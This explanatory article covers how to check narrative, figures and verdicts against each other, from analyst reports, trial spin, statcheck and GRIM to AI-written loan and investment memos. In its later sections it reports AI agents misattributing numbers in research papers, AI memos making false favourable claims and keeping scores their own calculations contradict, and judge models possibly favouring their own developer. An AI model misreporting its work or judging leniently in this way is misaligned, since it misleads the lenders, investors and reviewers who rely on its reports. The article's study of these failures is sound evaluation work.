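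The narrative in an analyst's report can also disagree with the report's forecast. Abnormal tone in company press releases mainly raised suspicions of spin, but several studies suggest that the words in analysts' reports contain information the analyst hasn't yet turned into a number.

Xiao and Zang (2025) found in *Vague Knowledge* that a report's tone predicts both the error in the analyst's current forecast and the analyst's later revisions. The relationship was stronger where the language was vaguer and uncertainty was higher. They argue that analysts often know something too vaguely to quantify it. For example, an analyst who senses that demand is improving may write more positively now and raise the forecast next quarter, once sales figures support it.

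The extra information is modest. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, hid the company name and target price in 41,640 reports from one brokerage and had a language model score the remaining text on ten questions, such as whether profitability would improve. When they predicted whether the next target price would rise or stay the same, adding the text scores to the latest revision and the company's sector raised the AUC from 0.621 to 0.640. For cuts, the AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.612.

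Kim and Lim found that reports describing a share as undervalued were less likely to raise the target price at the same time, after controlling for the other scores. They suggest that an analyst can call a share cheap as a reason to keep the existing target. A checker who expects praise to come with a higher target would therefore wrongly flag a coherent report as mismatched.

The text of a report can contain mistaken judgement as well as good judgement that the numbers lack. Ke (2024), in *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, used more than 1.1 million reports and found that the text predicted both revisions to forecasts and errors in them. Analysts' long-term forecasts overreacted to information about operations, management and the wider economy, which reports tend to present as stories with few numbers. The analysts appear to have been misled by these stories, which would explain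 the errors without any intent to mislead others.

### Spin in clinical trials

Medical researchers have a clearer benchmark for their conclusions than financial analysts do. A clinical trial normally names a primary outcome, the main result it was designed to measure. Researchers then calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. If the result for the primary outcome isn't significant and the paper still recommends the treatment as effective, its conclusion doesn't match its main result.

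Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes*, measured how often trial reports contain spin. They defined spin as reporting that, "from whatever motive", presents the treatment as beneficial despite a nonsignificant primary outcome or distracts from that result. From 616 trial reports published in December 2006, they selected the 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome that was not statistically significant, and two readers examined each one for spin.

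| Part of the article | Share with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 18% |
| Results in the abstract | 38% |
| Conclusions in the abstract | 58% |
| Results in the main text | 29% |
| Discussion | 43% |
| Conclusions in the main text | 50% |

Spin was most common in the conclusions of the abstract, the part busy readers are most likely to see. Authors can report every number correctly and still stress a secondary outcome that did reach significance, or say that patients improved during the trial without mentioning that the comparison group improved about as much.

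Spin also affects specialists. In a later experiment, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials, either with spin or rewritten to remove it. Those who read the abstracts with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10.

The 2010 study shows which way the conclusions leaned, but not how often authors understate a good result, because every trial in the sample had a disappointing primary result. It also didn't establish why authors wrote as they did. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 studies of spin and found inconclusive evidence linking it to funding, the most obvious motive. Authors may believe in a treatment they have worked on for years, or expect a journal to prefer positive results.

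### Recomputing p-values

Some mismatches can be found without judging the wording. Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, which can be calculated from the other two. The program statcheck, a precursor to the automated checks now run on AI reports, extracts these results from an article and recomputes the p-value to check the reported one.

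Suppose a paper reports *t*(28) = 2.00, *p* < 0.05. The correct two-sided p-value is about 0.055, so the result just misses significance. Statcheck would flag this as a gross inconsistency because the recalculation changes the conclusion. If the paper reported a p-value of 0.03 and the correct value was 0.02, that would be an ordinary inconsistency.

Nuijten and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. About half of the articles with results it could check had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. The share of individual p-values that were inconsistent was much smaller, since most articles report many of them.

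Gross inconsistencies were more common in p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than in those reported as non-significant (0.97%). An earlier study of 281 articles (Bakker and Wicherts, 2011) also found that errors often matched the researchers' expectations.

Motivated reasoning could produce this pattern without anyone falsifying a number. A researcher who expects an effect may recheck a disappointing p-value of 0.06 but accept a welcome 0.04 without rechecking it. The pattern could also arise if errors are equally common in both directions but journals prefer significant results, because more of the errors that create significance would then be published. The published papers alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

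The dispute over false alarms grew after August 2016, when Chris Hartgerink, a statcheck user and co-author of the 2016 study, posted automated reports on about 50,000 papers to the website PubPeer. The German Psychological Society objected that some of these public reports flagged errors in correct work. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2017) identified legitimate corrections for multiple comparisons as a source of false alarms. A researcher who runs three comparisons may multiply each p-value by three to allow for the greater chance of a fluke, turning 0.02 into 0.06. Statcheck would recompute 0.02 and report a gross inconsistency, even though the correction was valid.

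Nuijten and colleagues responded in 2017 by comparing statcheck with manual checks. Depending on the settings and on what counted as an error, statcheck caught between 85.3% and 100% of real inconsistencies and wrongly flagged between 0% and 4% of consistent results. If both rates were at their worst and one p-value in ten were really inconsistent, about 30% of its flags would be false alarms. Böschen (2024) instead criticised the program for missing results that depart even slightly from the standard reporting format.

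These rates are for faulty arithmetic, not for bias, and most of the errors statcheck finds don't alter a conclusion.

### Averages that can't exist

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average is possible, using only the average and the sample size. If people answer a question in whole numbers, their answers must add up to a whole number, which rules out many averages for a given sample size.

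For example, a paper reports that 24 people rated a product from 1 to 7 and gave it an average of 4.35. The total would have to be 24 × 4.35 = 104.4, which is impossible. The nearest totals give:

*104 / 24 = 4.33*

*105 / 24 = 4.38*

No set of 24 whole-number answers averages 4.35. But if one person skipped the question, the other 23 answers could add up to 100, and 100/23 rounds to 4.35. The average would then be correct, but the stated sample size would be wrong for that question.

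With 24 people, only 24 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so GRIM would detect about 76% of randomly mistyped averages. It detects fewer errors as the sample grows, and none once the sample reaches around 100 people, for averages reported to two decimals. Averaging several questions per person has the same effect as adding people.

In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) started with 260 articles from leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had several. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine. All nine contained at least one reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections. This is a good record for a test that takes a minute, but the nine articles may not be representative, since authors who share their data may differ from those who don't.

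GRIM can show that an average is impossible but not what the correct one is, so by itself it can't establish whether errors favour a hypothesis. In the best-known case, the evidence about how the research was done came from a 2016 blog post by Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University. He praised a visiting researcher who had kept analysing the data from a failed study until it yielded publishable results. Critics then applied GRIM and similar checks to four of the resulting papers and found about 150 inconsistencies. Cornell concluded in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct.

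### The auditor's three possibilities

Auditors have a formal procedure for checking whether a company's narrative fits its accounts. International Standard on Auditing 720 (Revised), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued in 2015, covers the "other information" in an annual report, such as the chief executive's review. The auditor must read it, compare selected amounts with the financial statements, and consider whether it fits what the auditor learned during the audit. This goes further than comparing parts of the report with each other, because the auditor has seen contracts, bank records and board minutes that readers have not. But it is much less thorough than an audit, and the auditor gives no opinion on the narrative.

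Under the standard, text can be a misstatement because it is false or because it misleads by omitting or obscuring something readers need to understand the matter. The phrase "strong momentum" next to a falling margin could be a misstatement even if sales did grow.

When an auditor sees what appears to be a material inconsistency, they must discuss it with management and, if necessary, investigate further. They must then decide whether the narrative or the financial statements are misstated, or whether their own understanding of the company needs updating.

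In the loan memo, the recommendation could be wrong, the model could have miscalculated EBITDA, or the reviewer may not know about the warehouse sale. Statcheck's critics made a similar point about corrected p-values, where the mistake was in the checker's assumptions about what the author had done.

If the narrative is wrong or misleading, the standard requires the auditor to ask managers to correct it, but not to work out why they wrote it. If they refuse, the auditor takes the matter to the board. If the board won't act either, the auditor may disclose the misstatement in the audit report or resign where the law allows. In rare cases, the refusal casts so much doubt on managers' honesty that the auditor can no longer rely on the evidence they supplied for the accounts.

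## How are an AI report's words, numbers and verdict checked against each other?

Software can check every number and sentence in an AI-generated report because repeating a check takes very little extra work, whereas an auditor comparing a chief executive's review with the accounts checks only selected amounts. For the loan memo, a reviewer would split the text into claims, recompute the figures, and test whether the prose describes them fairly and whether the verdict follows. A simple program can do the arithmetic, but a language model usually judges the wording and recommendations, and it makes mistakes of its own.

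### Splitting the memo into claims

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 3% | 206 / 200 | Correct |
| Operating margin fell from 12% to 9% | Compare with the borrower's accounts | Unknown from the memo alone |
| Debt is 4.2 times EBITDA | 105 / 25 | Correct |
| Debt is within the ceiling (implied) | Is 4.2 at most 3.5? | False |
| "Strong momentum" | Compare with growth and margin | Disputable |
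| Approve | Does it follow from the ratio and the ceiling? | Only if policy allows exceptions |

The memo's recommendation to approve implies that the debt is within the ceiling, but the memo never states this. A checker that extracts only explicit statements would therefore miss the memo's worst problem.

Rules for extracting numbers can also leave gaps. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a study of research papers written by AI agents, excluded plain whole numbers because most are counts or years. It also excluded single-digit values because they match too many unrelated numbers. These rules are sensible for scientific papers, but in the loan memo they would skip the revenue, debt and EBITDA figures and leave only the 12% margin, the 4.2 ratio and the 3.5 ceiling.

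Checking different claims takes different skills. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models separately on finding errors planted in financial prose, computing answers from a database and writing analysis. Models with similar overall scores had different strengths, and models specialised for finance wrote passable analysis but were poor at auditing. A model that writes good memos for a lender may therefore not be good at checking them.

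### Recomputing the figures

Recomputing a ratio requires a tolerance for rounding, because a reported 4.2 could be anything from 4.15 to 4.25. Statcheck and GRIM apply the same kind of arithmetic to p-values and averages. Knowing which figures should agree is harder. The memo's revenue and margin imply an operating profit of about $18.5m, while EBITDA is $25m. The $6.5m difference may not be an error, because EBITDA adds back depreciation and amortization, which the memo doesn't list. A checker that required the two figures to match would raise a false alarm.

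In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) found that this kind of mistake is common. Panda made many copies of the annual financial statements of 43 large US companies and planted one error in each copy by changing a single number by 0.5% to 20%. A simple program tested 15 relationships that held in all the original statements, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. It raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of the errors. When Panda extended the program to 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. Some of the added rules hold only if the statement lists everything. For example, a rule that capital expenditure equals cash spent on investing fails for any company that also bought another business.

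Language models could in principle recognise when a list is incomplete. Panda gave 14 models 43 clean statements, 62 statements with a planted error, and a checklist of relationships to test.

| Model | Errors caught | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |

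Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. Bad arithmetic rarely caused these false alarms. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41, the model added correctly but misinterpreted the result. For example, it added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2bn, and reported an inconsistency with total current assets of $35.0bn. The total included other assets that the simplified statement left out.

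The checklist may have encouraged this, because it listed simplified subtotals without warning that items might be missing. Panda wrote a version with that warning but did not compare the models on it, so the false alarm rates may reflect the prompt as much as the models. Still, a newer model isn't automatically a better checker, since GPT-5.5 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also partly due to how the errors were planted. A 0.5% error turned $532m into $534.66m in a statement otherwise reported in whole millions, so the decimals revealed the error. After Panda rounded the planted numbers, the model caught 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. Because the test included only 43 clean statements, the model's actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

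### Correct arithmetic, wrong source

Suppose the memo's $25m is last year's EBITDA. Dividing $105m by $25m still gives 4.2, and all the figures are consistent with each other. But operating profit has fallen by about $5.5m since last year, so if nothing else changed, this year's EBITDA is about $19.5m and the debt ratio is 5.4. A reviewer could find this error only by checking where the $25m came from.

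Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how common such errors are in papers that nine AI agents wrote for a public benchmark, Into the Unknown. The benchmark released each agent's working files along with its papers, so the researchers could look for the source of each number. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers: 158 came from the right source, 53 had no proper support, and 45 were settings or extraction errors.

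Of those 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The other six were missing from the available files. The researchers had oversampled numbers that their software had certified. After correcting for this, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

| Reported in the paper | Where the number came from |
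|---|---|
| Error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline it was supposed to beat |
| Error of 0.144 for a control condition | A different experimental condition |
| Overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

Even the six missing numbers may not be made up, because an agent can compute a value without saving it or quote one from earlier research. The study checked where the numbers came from but didn't test whether the errors favoured the agents' own methods, so it isn't direct evidence of bias.

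An obvious way to automate the check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. This accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, because nearly all of them were in the files somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also tests whether the number's label fits the sentence reporting it. The program finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, then scores how well the words around the number match the words in the entry's label and file path:

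*score = shared words / (√(distinct words in either) × √(words around the number))*

The best entry must score at least 0.12. To guard against coincidence, the program repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the original number only if every decoy scores lower.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", a match that scored 0.38. No decoy between 0.8739 and 0.8759 scored as high, so the program certified the number. Another paper gave an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

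Of the 85 numbers the program certified, people judged 78 to be correctly sourced, or 92% (95% confidence interval 84–97%). The researchers had fixed the program's thresholds before labelling any numbers, and on papers set aside for a final test it was right on 27 of 29. But it certified only about 23% of the results in the papers. Treating an uncertified number as wrong would be a mistake more often than not, because people traced an estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers to the right source in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample.

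The program often missed sound numbers, either because a sentence reported several results at once, which diluted the match, or because an unrelated log entry scored higher than the real source. It can also certify a wrong number. For example, the words around the memo's EBITDA might be "borrower EBITDA current year", while the only matching entry is labelled "borrower EBITDA prior year". These share three of five distinct words and would score 3/(√5 × √4), or 0.67, well above the threshold even though the year is wrong.

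A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, made a different trade-off when given the same evidence as the human labellers. It accepted 95% of the correctly sourced numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The program wrongly certified only seven of all 53 unsupported numbers. Both checkers accepted 52 of the numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, and 51 of those were correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the program certify what it can, then using the model to sort the rest for human review.

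They also ran the program on 99 of the benchmark's papers. It certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, but only 8–17% from each of the other seven agents. These are lower bounds, since the program misses many sound numbers. The benchmark's own judge model had rated one of those seven, Claude Opus 5.5, almost as highly as the OpenAI agents, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers. One possible reason, which the researchers treat as a hypothesis, is that the judge examined only a few headline figures per paper.

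A lender would do better to insert the memo's figures directly from labelled files than to let the model retype them. A reviewer could then see at once which year's EBITDA the memo used.

### Does the prose describe the figures fairly?

A program can't check a phrase like "strong momentum" by recalculating it, but a reviewer can ask which figures the phrase refers to, whether any other figures point the opposite way, and whether the prose mentions them. In the loan memo, the phrase may refer to sales, but the margin and the debt ratio point the other way, and the prose mentions neither. Reviewers who disagree about whether 3% growth is "strong" can still agree that the prose leaves out the debt ratio.

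*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how well models find disagreements within a document. Its benchmark, FIND, has 375 test documents, mostly financial reports and economic analyses, each with an inconsistency that a financial expert inserted. These included wrong totals and conceptual errors, such as a sentence that classed revenue due in more than a year as a short-term liability. The models had to list every inconsistency they found and quote the conflicting passages.

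The best model, GPT-5, found 64% of the inserted inconsistencies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. The paper describes this as missing "almost half", though GPT-5 missed 36%. These models are more than a year old, and later ones may do better.

Length made a large difference. GPT-5 found 87% of the inconsistencies in labour market reports averaging about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), but only 43% in municipal bond disclosures averaging 123,000. A two-page loan memo should be easier to check than either, although the borrower's full accounts would not be.

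The models did much worse on errors that had occurred naturally. Analysts had already found mistakes in 45 financial reports, mostly wrong sums in long tables, and the best models found only 7–11% of those mistakes. A spreadsheet formula would be a better way to check the sums.

The models also flagged problems that nobody had planted. On 50 computational linguistics papers, Lovering and colleagues judged 136 of GPT-5's 196 flags to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. The other 60 are about one false alarm per paper, which is tolerable if each takes a minute to dismiss. On a sample of FIND's own documents, about 52% of the flags for unplanted problems were correct. None of the errors in the linguistics papers changed a paper's conclusions, so even a correct flag may not affect the verdict.

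Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. When financial experts independently graded GPT-5's flags as real, not real or unsure, they agreed on only 58.8% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.31. They settled the differences by discussion. If experts disagree this often about whether two passages conflict, a checker's measured accuracy on a phrase like "strong momentum" will depend heavily on who grades it.

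### Abnormal tone for a set of memos

The accounting approach avoids arguments over single phrases by comparing many documents. No published study appears to have calculated abnormal tone for AI-generated reports, so what follows is a proposal. Using a few thousand memos that one model wrote under the same instructions, a lender could fit a regression such as:

*tone = α + β₁(revenue growth) + β₂(change in margin) + β₃(debt ratio − ceiling) + β₄(debt ratio − ceiling)² + ε*

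The constant α captures how positive the model's tone usually is, the squared term allows for a curved relationship, and the residual ε is again the abnormal tone. The lender should check the source of the figures first, because a wrong EBITDA would make the expected tone wrong too.

Suppose the regression predicts a tone of 0.3% from the borrower's figures in the loan memo, but the 600-word memo has a tone of 1%. Its abnormal tone is 0.7 percentage points, or about four extra positive words, which is too few to show that a single memo is biased.

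Group averages would be more informative. The lender could include the line saying that the relationship manager expects approval when generating some of the memos, and add a variable for that line to the same regression. Its coefficient would estimate how much the line shifts tone among borrowers with similar figures. A second regression could predict the chance of approval from the same figures and variable, to show whether the line also shifts verdicts.

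This method is limited because it treats the model's average behaviour as normal. If the model describes every borrower too favourably by the same amount, α absorbs the bias and the residuals look unremarkable. To detect this bias, the lender would need an outside baseline, such as memos that experienced credit officers wrote about the same borrowers.

### Asking a judge whether the verdict follows

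The last step is to test the verdict, commonly by giving a second model, called a judge, the reasoning and the conclusion and asking whether they are consistent. It helps to split this question in two, because a single answer would blur false premises with faulty inference. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), the judge checked separately whether the reasoning contained false premises and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. In the loan memo, "strong momentum, so approve" has a doubtful premise but a conclusion that more or less follows. "Debt is 4.2 times EBITDA against a ceiling of 3.5, so approve" has true premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow.

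For a set of reports, the judge's answers give an agreement rate. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, define it for reasoning traces and answers. The same formula works for memos if the narrative and figures take the place of the trace and the verdict takes the place of the answer:

*agreement rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[judge(reasoningᵢ, verdictᵢ) = "consistent"]*

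Here *N* is the number of reports, and the bracket equals 1 if the judge labels report *i* consistent and 0 otherwise. If the judge labels 1,600 of 2,000 reports consistent, the agreement rate is 80%.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge a vision-language model's answers to multiple-choice questions about videos. The agreement rate was 79.7%, and human experts who checked 50 examples found a rate of 82%. These similar rates are reassuring, but a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. They also don't show that the judge and the experts flagged the same answers.

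An agreement rate includes the judge's own errors. If the judge catches a share *h* of real mismatches and wrongly flags a share *f* of consistent reports, a lender can correct for them:

*true mismatch rate = (share flagged − f) / (h − f)*

Suppose the judge flags 20% of memos and catches 90% of real mismatches. If it wrongly flags 5% of consistent memos, the true mismatch rate is about 18%. If it wrongly flags 15%, the true rate is under 7%. A lender that hasn't measured its judge's false alarm rate therefore knows little about how many of its memos contain mismatches.

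A judge can also give consistent results that are wrong. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, the official judge graded every paper four times and reached the same result on 90% of criteria. When the researchers regraded 30 of the papers with a different model and setup, 12 passed the integrity test, compared with six under the official judge. They did not establish which judge was closer to a human expert. Anyone who publishes an agreement rate should name the judge and its instructions, because another judge might produce a very different rate.

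Huang and colleagues also ran a test that needs no judge, in which they kept a model's reasoning fixed, shuffled the answer options and asked it to choose again. The model with the 79.7% agreement rate repeated its answer only 49.8% of the time on the same benchmark. The researchers attribute such failures partly to reasoning that ends with an option's letter, such as "(C)", which refers to a different answer once the options move. A lender could try something similar by reversing its rating scale, so that 1 means "approve" instead of "decline", and asking the model to rate the loan again from the same analysis.

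### Hiding the verdict

A judge that can see the word "approve" may be swayed by it. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, gave language models analysts' reports with the original rating left in, removed or altered. As Kim and Lim summarise the results, visible ratings could influence the models' own ratings. The hidden-verdict test avoids this by removing the recommendation and asking a reader, human or model, to predict it from the rest of the report:

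*prediction rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[predicted verdictᵢ = actual verdictᵢ]*

A reader could predict the loan memo's verdict twice, once from the narrative alone and once from the figures alone. The reader would predict approval from the narrative, and a decline from the figures and the lender's ceiling. Comparing each prediction with the actual verdict would show which part of the memo disagrees with it.

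To hide the verdict, someone has to remove clues to it throughout the text, not only in the last line, while keeping the reasoning. Hu and Zhao note that analysts' reports tend to give the rating in the first sentence. A memo might also mention "the approved facility" halfway down.

A harder problem to fix is that a capable model reading the report may ignore its reasoning and solve the problem itself. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a student's flawed working on a maths problem, hid the final answer and told them to continue the student's logic without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the correct answer 70.4% of the time. A much smaller model trained to follow flawed reasoning reached the student's answer 70.2% of the time.

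The same thing could happen with loan memos. A strong reader that sees a ratio of 4.2 against a ceiling of 3.5 will probably predict "decline", whatever argument the memo makes for approval. That prediction is a useful second opinion on the loan, but it doesn't show whether the memo's argument leads to its verdict. A memo that carefully justified an exception could fail the test.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can also predict a text classifier's labels without using an explanation of how it works. They asked models to predict the labels it had given to new examples, with and without explanations. The classifier had mislabelled half the examples, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, models that saw only the task description and the possible labels scored above 70%,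 so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations raised most models' scores only slightly.

When the researchers replaced the labels with neutral names such as "Class_1", the readers could no longer rely on what they already knew. But the best-scoring explanation then only revealed which real label each neutral name stood for, and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

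These results suggest adding a control to the loan test, in which the reader predicts the verdict from the borrower's accounts and the lending policy, without the memo. If the reader predicts 80% of verdicts correctly with the memo and 76% without it, the memo's reasoning has added only four percentage points to the reader's accuracy. The sample should contain similar numbers of approvals and rejections, because a reader that always predicts "approve" would score 90% at a lender that approves nine applications in ten. It should also include many verdicts that depart from the policy, because the memo's argument matters most in those cases.

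### A model checking its own work

The easiest option is to ask the model that wrote the memo to check it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models apply the same standard when writing text and when evaluating it later. They asked each model to write text with a particular property, then asked the same model in a separate prompt whether the text had that property. For example, a model had to give a correct answer with a flawed justification, then judge whether the justification was flawed.

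On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the average score was 0.58 for correct answers with flawed reasons and −0.08, or roughly chance, for correct answers with incomplete reasons. A memo that recommends approval because of a warehouse sale but never mentions the sale has incomplete reasons, so its author may be a poor choice to spot the gap.

The low score may partly reflect an unclear task. The researchers' example of incomplete reasoning is that 11 is the prime number among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. That is enough to settle the question, so a model could reasonably label the reasoning complete.

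A model that agrees with itself more often is not necessarily a safer checker. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a standard medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. The study is weak evidence that consistency does harm, because it covered only ten models and included no experiment to separate cause from coincidence, but it gives no support to the idea that a model which agrees with itself is more reliable.

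The loan memo shows why agreement can mislead. If the model misread the ceiling as 4.5 because the policy document is badly laid out, it may well make the same mistake when it checks the memo, and so confirm that 4.2 is within the limit.

A program that reads the ceiling from a database would not repeat that mistake. For questions that need judgement, a different model is a better checker than the one that wrote the report, but it may not be fully independent. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models from different developers made highly correlated errors. Judges may also favour models from their own developer. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as their second judge, it was more lenient than the official judge overall, especially towards papers by Anthropic's agents. With only 30 papers, that difference between developers was not statistically significant.

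## How often do AI analyses contradict themselves?

In tests from 2026, about four in ten AI-written investment memos contained at least one claim that the company's own filings contradicted, and more than eight in ten AI-written research papers failed an integrity check. These tests mostly compared reports with their sources or working files, rather than looking for contradictions within a report. They also rarely checked whether the errors favoured a particular conclusion, which would suggest bias, or followed no pattern, which would suggest carelessness.

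### Investment memos

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos, with each agent covering 30 large companies in each of 12 quarters. Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote theirs in June 2026, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash in August. Each agent received the company's official documents and was told to use nothing else. A program extracted 77,272 claims and compared them with the same documents, labelling a claim "refuted" only if the documents directly contradicted it. Human reviewers checked 200 of the refuted claims and agreed with the label on 188.

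| Agent | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim | Memos expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.77% | 36.9% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 1.28% | 40.6% | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 1.17% | 40.3% | 43% |
| Qwen | 1.19% | 41.1% | 47% |

The last column comes from a formula that Luo and colleagues give for illustration. If each of *n* claims has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A Codex memo has about 63 claims, so an error rate of 1.77% would mean that about 68% of memos had at least one error. The actual share was much lower because Codex's errors were concentrated in fewer memos, 25 of which had six or more. Of its 402 refuted claims, 132 wrongly stated that the company had not disclosed a figure, a mistake Codex could repeat in several sections of one memo.

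Luo and colleagues' program also recalculated some of the changes reported in the memos' own tables and refuted at most one claim per agent. The sample memo in the paper, which Codex wrote about the retailer Home Depot, suggests that contradictions are more common than this result implies. It puts the quarter's net sales at $39.7bn, then lists sales of $52.8bn for building materials, $51.8bn for decor and $48.6bn for hardlines. These add up to $153.2bn, nearly four times the total, presumably because they are full-year figures. The same paragraph reports both that decor sales fell by 0.3% and that "no listed driver declined".

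The program labelled the net sales claim "verified" and the others "partially verified". It checked each claim separately against the company's documents, so it wasn't designed to detect conflicts between claims. The study therefore gives a good estimate of how often memos contradict their sources, but not of how often they contradict themselves.

### Testing whether errors lean one way

The false statement that nothing declined makes Home Depot look better, which fits the memo's "constructive" verdict. The memo also wrongly states that the company did not disclose comparable sales growth, a measure that usually leaves out recently opened or acquired stores. The earnings release listed it as 0.8%. A reader who sees only the 14.1% rise in total sales could easily overestimate demand. But this is a single memo, and Luo and colleagues did not test the direction of errors across the other 1,439.

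A simple test would count how many of the wrong figures make the company look better than the correct ones would. If the errors were careless, about half might do so. Luo and colleagues found 180 wrong values in Claude Code's memos. With that many independent errors, chance alone would usually produce a share between 43% and 57%, so 70% would be strong evidence of bias. Repeated errors within a memo would widen that range.

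Half isn't always the right benchmark, though. An agent that carelessly copies last year's figures will make a shrinking company look better than it is and a growing one look worse. In the loan memo, last year's EBITDA would make the borrower look stronger only because its profits have since fallen. A tester could distinguish carelessness from a general bias towards good news by comparing growing and shrinking companies. The bias would make both groups look better, while stale figures would help only the shrinking companies.

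### Scores that don't follow from the calculation

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) looked more closely at how models turn figures into a verdict. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's IBEX 35 share index from 0 to 1 on their prospects of beating the market. They assessed the reasoning themselves and sorted the errors into four groups: finding data, interpreting it, calculating with it, and explaining or correcting the result. They report no error rates, because these would depend heavily on the prompt and the model. They say errors became less common over the ten months but had not disappeared by the end.

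Several of the errors are mismatches that a reader could find without any outside information. For example, a company's valuation score was a weighted average of two measures, 60% for its price-to-earnings ratio and 40% for its price-to-book ratio. If those scored 0.5 and 0.7, the average would be 0.58, and no choice of weights could produce 0.75. The models sometimes gave averages outside the possible range. In other cases, a model:

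- repeated its previous final score even though its new calculation was different;
- acknowledged that a company's return on equity was wrong, then kept using the wrong figure;
- gave a score of 0.72 but could not reproduce the factors or weights behind it.

The published examples err in both directions. One model calculated a score of 0.71 when the correct answer was 0.56, and another gave every bank a default score of 0.85. In the other direction, models treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, although it can mean a share is cheap, and one cut a score from 0.58 to 0.55 for "uncertainty" without explaining the size of the cut. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk chose these cases to illustrate types of error, so the examples can't show which direction is more common.

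When the researchers reviewed the models' answers and prompted them to fix mistakes in their reasoning, a portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring shares and bet against the five lowest beat the index by an average of 3.04% a month, up from 2.24%. But the proportion of companies that the models correctly expected to beat or trail the index barely changed, from 57.9% to 57.1%.

### Target prices compared with professional reports

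*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of direction. It uses 100 professional reports from two firms, labelled Firm A and Firm B, on 25 US companies in the first two quarters of fiscal year 2025. Four AI research agents wrote matching reports in each firm's format. The agents came from OpenAI (o3), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro), xAI (Grok 4) and Perplexity (Sonar Reasoning). These models are now more than a year old.

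Haque and colleagues compared each report's target price with the actual share price three and six months later. Their mean absolute error measures how far off the targets were, whether too high or too low. Their mean bias keeps the sign, so errors in opposite directions cancel out:

*mean bias = average of (target price − actual price) / actual price*

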